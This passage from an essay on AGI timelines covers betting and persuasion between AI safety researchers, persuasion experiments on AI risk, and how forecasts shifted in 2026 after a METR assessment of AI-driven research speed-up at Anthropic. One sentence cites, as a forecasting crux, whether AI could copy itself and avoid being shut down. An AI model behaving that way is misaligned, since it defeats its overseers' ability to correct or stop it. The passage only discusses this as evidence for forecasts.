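If AI passes, both researchers' credences will be above the break-even point of 25%, and both should work on the tests for dangerous behaviour. If it fails, both credences will be below 25%, and they should prefer slower work such as the theory of goals. A weaker proxy wouldn't bring them into agreement. If AI had a 90% chance of passing when AGI is near and a 70% chance when it isn't, a pass would raise the doubtful researcher's credence only from 15% to 18%. Barnett's benchmarks were probably proxies of this kind. He looked at them too late, so both researchers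 should look at the actual test before agreeing to the percentages.

Official statistics are harder to dispute than a research test. Grilo later bet the forecaster David Manheim $2,000 that US unemployment would be below 8% in 2027. But so far AI has advanced quickly without large effects on employment, so low unemployment in 2027 would be weak evidence that AGI is far away.

The researchers should also name a judge and say what happens if that person is unavailable. Barnett and Besiroglu planned to settle any argument about the dishwasher robot by emailing the first author of the relevant paper or video. Using a question on a forecasting website to settle the bet is convenient, but the site may close, reword the question, or take years to recognise that AGI has arrived. Each of these favours the person who bet on a later date.

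Exceptions to a bet need the same care. One person who wanted to take Barnett and Besiroglu's bet asked for it to be void if the major AI companies deliberately slowed down. Readers then disagreed about whether OpenAI had done so by testing GPT-4 for several months before releasing it. The two researchers don't need this exception, because their credences already account for the possibility of a pause.

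Finally, they should write down what the loser will do differently, and do so before the test, while neither knows who will lose. Neither Grilo and Colbourn nor Barnett and Besiroglu included this in their bets. The doubtful researcher could agree to start on the tests in January 2028 if AI passes, and the colleague could agree to move to slower work if it fails. They would need to check the payoffs again then, since a year would have passed. But each would be following their own probabilities, so neither would have to work on a premise they still rejected, as they might if they had staked labour instead of money.

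## Persuading colleagues and what changes their forecasts

The colleague could also try to change the doubtful researcher's mind. Someone who found the arguments for early AGI convincing would work on the tests at full effectiveness and wouldn't need labour or money in return. Kokotajlo had this in mind in November 2020, when he offered to pay people to talk to him.

### Paying for conversations

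Kokotajlo proposed paying someone with longer timelines for a recorded two-hour conversation and the right to two more hours later. He hoped this would move them towards his view sooner than they would have moved anyway. He would also hear their reasons, which might lengthen his own timelines. He considered a public debate too, in which he would try to convince the audience instead of his opponent.

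Shah said he would sell an hour of his time for $1,000 even if it did no good, so four hours would cost at most $4,000, or about twice that while he was busy. Kokotajlo said he might pay it. But Shah also thought AI safety researchers should understand each other's positions, and said he would probably talk for free in a month or two. Another sceptic, Neel Nanda, offered to talk for free because he expected to find it interesting.

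Kokotajlo offered to pay for a later public admission that he had been right. Shah would have taken the money but expected to give Kokotajlo the credit anyway, so this offer was unnecessary too. Kokotajlo concluded that it would work best with people who would acknowledge him only if paid, "perhaps a narrow band of people".

Money was therefore not the main obstacle. Shah doubted that a conversation would change either person's position by much. In his experience, people with very different beliefs hardly changed their behaviour after talking, even if they said their views had shifted. He had noticed the same in himself. People did change over a year, but he thought this was more often because of reading than talking.

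Trying to persuade the doubtful researcher could be worthwhile even if it will probably fail. Suppose the yields in the running example come from five years of work. By the colleague's estimates, their own five years on the tests yield 2.5 units. Persuading the researcher to switch gains 1 unit, as much as two years of the colleague's work. If preparing and holding the conversation takes the colleague a week, it needs only about a 1% chance of success to be worth the time.

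Before agreeing to a call, another commenter asked for the writing Kokotajlo had found most persuasive and listed three reasons for doubt. One was that it might take too long to train an AI to deal competently with people. Kokotajlo had already written about all three or was doing so. If Shah is right about reading, the two researchers would also do well to start in writing. The doubtful researcher writes down their objections, the colleague answers in writing, and they talk only about the objections that remain.

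### Two experiments in persuasion

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute tested persuasion on a larger scale, in a four-month tournament where 169 people, about half superforecasters and half experts, forecast threats to humanity from AI, nuclear war, disease and other causes. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four stages of forecasting and discussion, with incentives to be accurate and to write explanations that improved other people's forecasts. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the hope was that the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill would lead them to common estimates, but Karger (2023), in *Forecasting existential risks*, reports large disagreements and "minimal convergence".

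The institute then tried a smaller and more intensive format, an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Rosenberg, Morris and colleagues (2024), in *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)*, describe how 11 people who were concerned about AI risk and 11 sceptics spent eight weeks in April and May 2023 reading, forecasting and talking. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. The forecasts of existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers, barely moved:

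| Median forecast | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI that outperforms humans in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year in which AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| One of several very bad outcomes from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

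Even the fall from 25% to 20% was only partly a result of the discussions. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts, three said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the result. Rosenberg and colleagues traced the disagreement to broader beliefs about how the world works. The sceptics started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the extinction of many large animals after humans arrived, and put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps. Definitions may also have contributed. In a comment on the results, Greenblatt asked whether AI would count as having displaced humans if people chose to follow the advice of AI systems that served their interests.

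The participants also looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change their forecasts. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. On average, the answer would shrink the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%. The research test that the doubtful researcher and the colleague might bet on would close between 22% and 36% of their gap on average, depending on whose probabilities one uses. Those figures use invented odds, and the collaboration's result suggests they are optimistic. However, a test in 2027 may be better evidence about AGI by 2031 than a test in 2030 is about catastrophe by 2100.

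Evidence that would persuade one group often left the other unmoved. The sceptics would be persuaded by seeing AI seek power or help to develop lethal technologies, while the concerned participants cared most about progress in alignment. The colleague should therefore ask the doubtful researcher what would change their mind, and not assume it is the same evidence that convinced the colleague.

Both experiments were mainly about risk. The two groups in the collaboration nearly agreed on whether very capable AI would exist by 2100, but disagreed about how soon it would take over from humans and what would happen then. There seems to be no comparable experiment on whether people can persuade each other about AGI in the next five years. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025) is the later journal version of the collaboration study.

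The institute also chose participants who disagreed strongly. At the start, the concerned group's median odds of catastrophe were more than 300 times the sceptics', whereas the colleague's odds of early AGI are only 5.7 times the doubtful researcher's. The smaller gap may be easier to close. Agreement would not have guaranteed accuracy, however. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups in the tournament underestimated AI progress.

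### Kokotajlo and Erdil after three years

Kokotajlo and Erdil have argued about timelines in public since at least 2023, when they and Ajeya Cotra debated their forecasts for the automation of remote work. Over dinner around that time, Kokotajlo and Erdil found a disagreement they could bet on. Kokotajlo is a philosopher who doesn't write code but has many ideas for machine-learning experiments. He thought that within four years, AI assistants would probably let him run most of them without human engineers. Erdil thought this probably wouldn't happen within fifteen years.

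According to Kokotajlo, he and Erdil agreed that Erdil would move towards Kokotajlo's position if the event they bet on happened within four years, and that Kokotajlo would move towards Erdil's if it did not. The four years end in late 2027.

Ord points out that between 2023 and March 2026, Kokotajlo moved his forecast later and Erdil moved his earlier. When the two met again in November 2026, Patel expected a debate but found that they agreed on much more than he had thought. They still differed on the probability of an intelligence explosion. Erdil doubts that AI could keep making research more efficient by many factors of ten with a fixed supply of chips and data. Kokotajlo thinks AI research is slightly more likely than not to become fully automated in 2027, and that progress will then probably accelerate a lot.

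They also made predictions for 2027. Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on Steam, a large online game shop, and can control robots that fold laundry at about human speed, while Kokotajlo expects superintelligence. By the end of 2027 they will know much more about whose prediction was closer, but they already agree that the world lacks a sensible plan.

Cotra's timelines became substantially shorter after the 2023 debate. In a later comment, she attributed this mainly to AI's performance on tasks lasting a few hours, which had improved almost twice as fast as she expected. She had also expected a product that could book flights and do simple shopping by then, but none had appeared. If one had, she wrote, her timelines would have matched Kokotajlo's. Kokotajlo thought the lack of such a product was weak evidence about when superintelligence would arrive.

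Two other AI safety researchers debated confidence in short timelines at length on a forum in 2025. They had trouble working out where they disagreed. One had given figures between 30% and 60%, the other thought AGI by 2030 very unlikely, and they meant different things by "high confidence". The more sceptical one said he would find it hard to know what to argue about with someone at 10%, but would expect to find a specific disagreement with someone at about 25% by asking for their reasons. By that standard, the gap between 15% and 50% is wide enough to be worth investigating.

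Readers of that debate disagreed even about how to interpret recent AI results. AI systems had failed to run a vending-machine business and struggled with a children's video game. One reader took this as a sign that they lacked a basic ability to get things done. One of the debaters replied that their performance was impressive because nobody had trained them for such tasks. The reader said competent behaviour by AI agents would raise their credence in short timelines to at least 75%. Another person asked for a measure that poor vision or weak motivation in the AI wouldn't distort, and the two settled on the length of realistic software tasks that AI could complete. They found a measurable crux in a few messages, which the main debate had struggled to do.

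Kokotajlo has also run an exercise in which people write out the future they consider most likely, stage by stage, and then discuss it. Participants told him the writing was more valuable than the discussion. This fits Shah's experience, and the two researchers could try the exercise with little effort.

### How forecasts changed during 2026

The AI Futures Project changed its forecasts repeatedly in 2026 and published its reasons each time. One of its milestones is an automated coder, AI so useful that a company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using it. A superhuman AI researcher is harder to build. The medians of Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland moved as follows:

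| 2026 | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The January dates were later than the ones they had held when they published *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) explain in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* why the dates then moved earlier. METR measures the length of software tasks that AI can complete, and new results persuaded Kokotajlo that this length was doubling about every 4 months instead of every 5.5. He had also assumed that an automated coder would have to complete, with 80% reliability, tasks that take a person three years. He lowered this requirement to one year, a judgment based on how much Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him rather than on a measurement.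 If the length doubles every four months, the lower requirement brings the date forward by about six months.

In August, Lifland and colleagues added a method based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. They assumed that the uplift minus one grows exponentially. If the uplift is u today and must reach U, and the excess over one doubles every d months, the time remaining is

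d × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, a target of 20 and a doubling time of 5 months, which put the target 21 months away, in May 2028. Surveys of Anthropic's staff, after a correction, suggested a doubling time of about 3.5 months, which would have given November 2027. He chose 5 months partly because his colleagues Lifland and Greenblatt, whose judgment he respects, thought growth was slower. That choice moved the result of this simple calculation about six months later.

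The largest change came in November, after METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. METR estimated that scores on a combined index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the nineteen months before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR staff guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

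From these figures, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7. (Adding 80% of the extra 0.9 to 1 gives the same number.) Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had put the probability of such a speed-up by November below 4%. They looked for the mistake in the model but reached no firm conclusion. Several simpler methods gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028 for a superhuman AI researcher.

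Within days, METR's report changed these forecasts more than eight weeks of discussion had changed anyone's in the adversarial collaboration. But Kokotajlo and Lifland had already built a model in which faster AI research leads quickly to AGI, so they knew what such a finding would mean for their forecasts. People with other expectations reacted differently. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, made only minor changes because he had already believed the companies when they said the same thing. Greenblatt, by contrast, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Three weeks after the report, Erdil still thought the evidence was too weak to justify high confidence in an intelligence explosion.

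People can also accept an early date without giving up their objections. For a year and a half, Patel had argued that AI is less productive than it looks because it can't learn as people do. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) still thinks it is wrong to say that current models could automate all white-collar work, but he expects superintelligence by 2030. One reader who uses AI at work all day told him that this didn't match his own experience at all.

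### What outsiders can check

The doubtful researcher can't examine most of the evidence behind METR's conclusions. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and wanted to withhold information that could help other AI developers. METR states that the redactions removed a majority of the evidence it found most informative. METR could disclose that the redactions existed and list the kinds of evidence they covered, but it warns that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

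The public numbers leave room for doubt. Other ways of analysing the benchmark scores give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so the result may not carry over to messier work. Mowshowitz adds that someone who looked only at released models could see one sudden improvement and otherwise no change of pace. The acceleration is clear only if you include Anthropic's internal models.

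Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calls the report the most important news about AI risk in the last couple of years. She works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the redacted material. She argues that AI improves through larger training runs and better methods, so if the growth of training runs hasn't changed, methods must be improving two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Finding better methods requires researchers and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and the computing power is fixed, researchers' output must rise by the square of that speedup, or four to nine times. Easy ideas also run out sooner, so she guesses that output is now about ten times higher. Anthropic staff informally estimate twelve times. The match is encouraging, but Cotra calls her figure very uncertain, and staff may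 overestimate how much AI helps them.

Her calculation is sensitive to the assumption about experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that if AI made researchers faster, Anthropic had a strong incentive to give them more computing power too. Tadepalli uses a model from Greenblatt in which the speed at which methods improve is proportional to

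(research labour)^0.55 × (computing power for research)^0.45

Doubling that speed with no extra computing power takes 3.5 times as much labour. If computing power also doubles, it takes only twice as much. Tadepalli concludes that AI's share of the acceleration is less than half, not 80%. AI could still have caused the acceleration indirectly, by making Anthropic's researchers faster and so giving the company more use for computing power. The distinction still matters for forecasts, because a company can't buy chips as fast as it can run more copies of an AI researcher, so an acceleration that depends on chips is easier to slow down.

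This dispute could decide the doubtful researcher's choice of project. Suppose they would put the chance of early AGI at 30% if they knew that AI had caused most of the acceleration, and at 10% if they knew it hadn't. Their 15% estimate then implies that they give METR's guess a 25% chance of being right, because 0.25 × 30 + 0.75 × 10 = 15. To reach the 25% break-even for early AGI, they would have to give METR's guess a 75% chance. They could get there without any argument about AGI in general if somebody they trust saw the redacted evidence and reported back, or if Anthropic published more of it later. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress should want to see the full report and subpoena Anthropic.

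### Urging others to act

A believer in near-term AGI who tries to persuade colleagues is asking them to take a risk. If AGI is late, the doubtful researcher will have spent years on tests that are out of date, and nobody will have developed the theory of goals. The believer should therefore give them the best available account of the evidence, including its weak points. Lifland and colleagues found a reasonable way to be both fast and honest when they hurried to publish their November forecast, which they thought was urgent. They warned that the modelling might contain errors, asked for corrections, and said they thought it very unlikely that any errors would undermine the main conclusions.

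They were less careful with the title, which said that the intelligence explosion would, it seemed, "Happen in 2027 After All", although the text gives only a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Ord warns about naming a year this way. Academics may mean it as a median, but most people hear it as the point after which they can complain that nothing has happened. If the year passes without the predicted event, they may dismiss the speaker and everyone who shares the speaker's concerns. In March 2026, Ord expected some of this to happen in 2027, because so many news outlets had reported *AI 2027* as a precise prediction.

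If AGI doesn't come, a researcher who gave a probability loses much less credibility than one who presented it as near-certain. If AGI has not arrived by the end of 2031, the doubtful researcher will have given that outcome only 1.7 times as much probability as a colleague who put the chance of AGI by then at 50%. If the colleague had said 95% to sound more urgent, the ratio would be 17. Christiano's forecast to Patel of about a one-in-three chance within a year is alarming enough to make people act, but it also implies about a two-in-three chance that the event won't happen, so he needn't be embarrassed if it doesn't.

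Saying nothing has costs too. Ord himself argues that people can't wait for the uncertainty to end, because by then only the crudest responses will be possible. A believer who stays silent to protect their reputation is preserving it for a future in which AGI comes late. The value of speaking up, on the other hand, is greatest if AGI comes early. The choice therefore has the same form as the choice between the two projects. With a credence of p in early AGI, the believer should speak when

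p × (good done if AGI is early) > (1 − p) × (credibility lost if AGI is late)

A colleague who gives near-term AGI a 50% chance should speak if the good done is larger than the loss of credibility. Giving a distribution instead of a date reduces the loss and probably keeps most of the good, since 50% is well above the 25% at which the doubtful researcher should switch.

Social pressure is harder to judge. In the adversarial collaboration, one of the most informative cruxes for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk. Rosenberg and colleagues think the more likely explanation is that people would take such a change as a sign of important new information. But some may defer to the people around them. Both look the same from outside, so a believer who hears a colleague agree can't easily tell whether the colleague inferred new information or deferred.

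The colleague would gain little from agreement without conviction. A researcher who says 50% in meetings but still believes 15% would expect to lose 0.4 units by switching to the tests. They would also work less well on them and might leave once the pressure stopped. Other people would count them as one more informed believer and might change their own plans as a result.

A researcher who believes AGI is near can test a method of persuasion by asking whether it would work equally well if AGI were decades away. Showing a colleague a new result, or answering their objections in writing, works better if the claim is true. Making them feel naive or disloyal works either way, so it gives them no reason to think the claim is true. The risk of such pressure is greatest when the believer controls the colleague's job or funding. The believer could then collect forecasts privately before anyone discusses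 them, and make clear that nobody's job or funding depends on their answer.

The colleague should also be open to persuasion. In 2020 Kokotajlo told Shah that his own view might be the one to change, and asked whether he came across as stubborn. If the colleague asks for two hours of the doubtful researcher's time but can't say what would lower their own 50% forecast, the researcher has good reason to spend the time reading instead.
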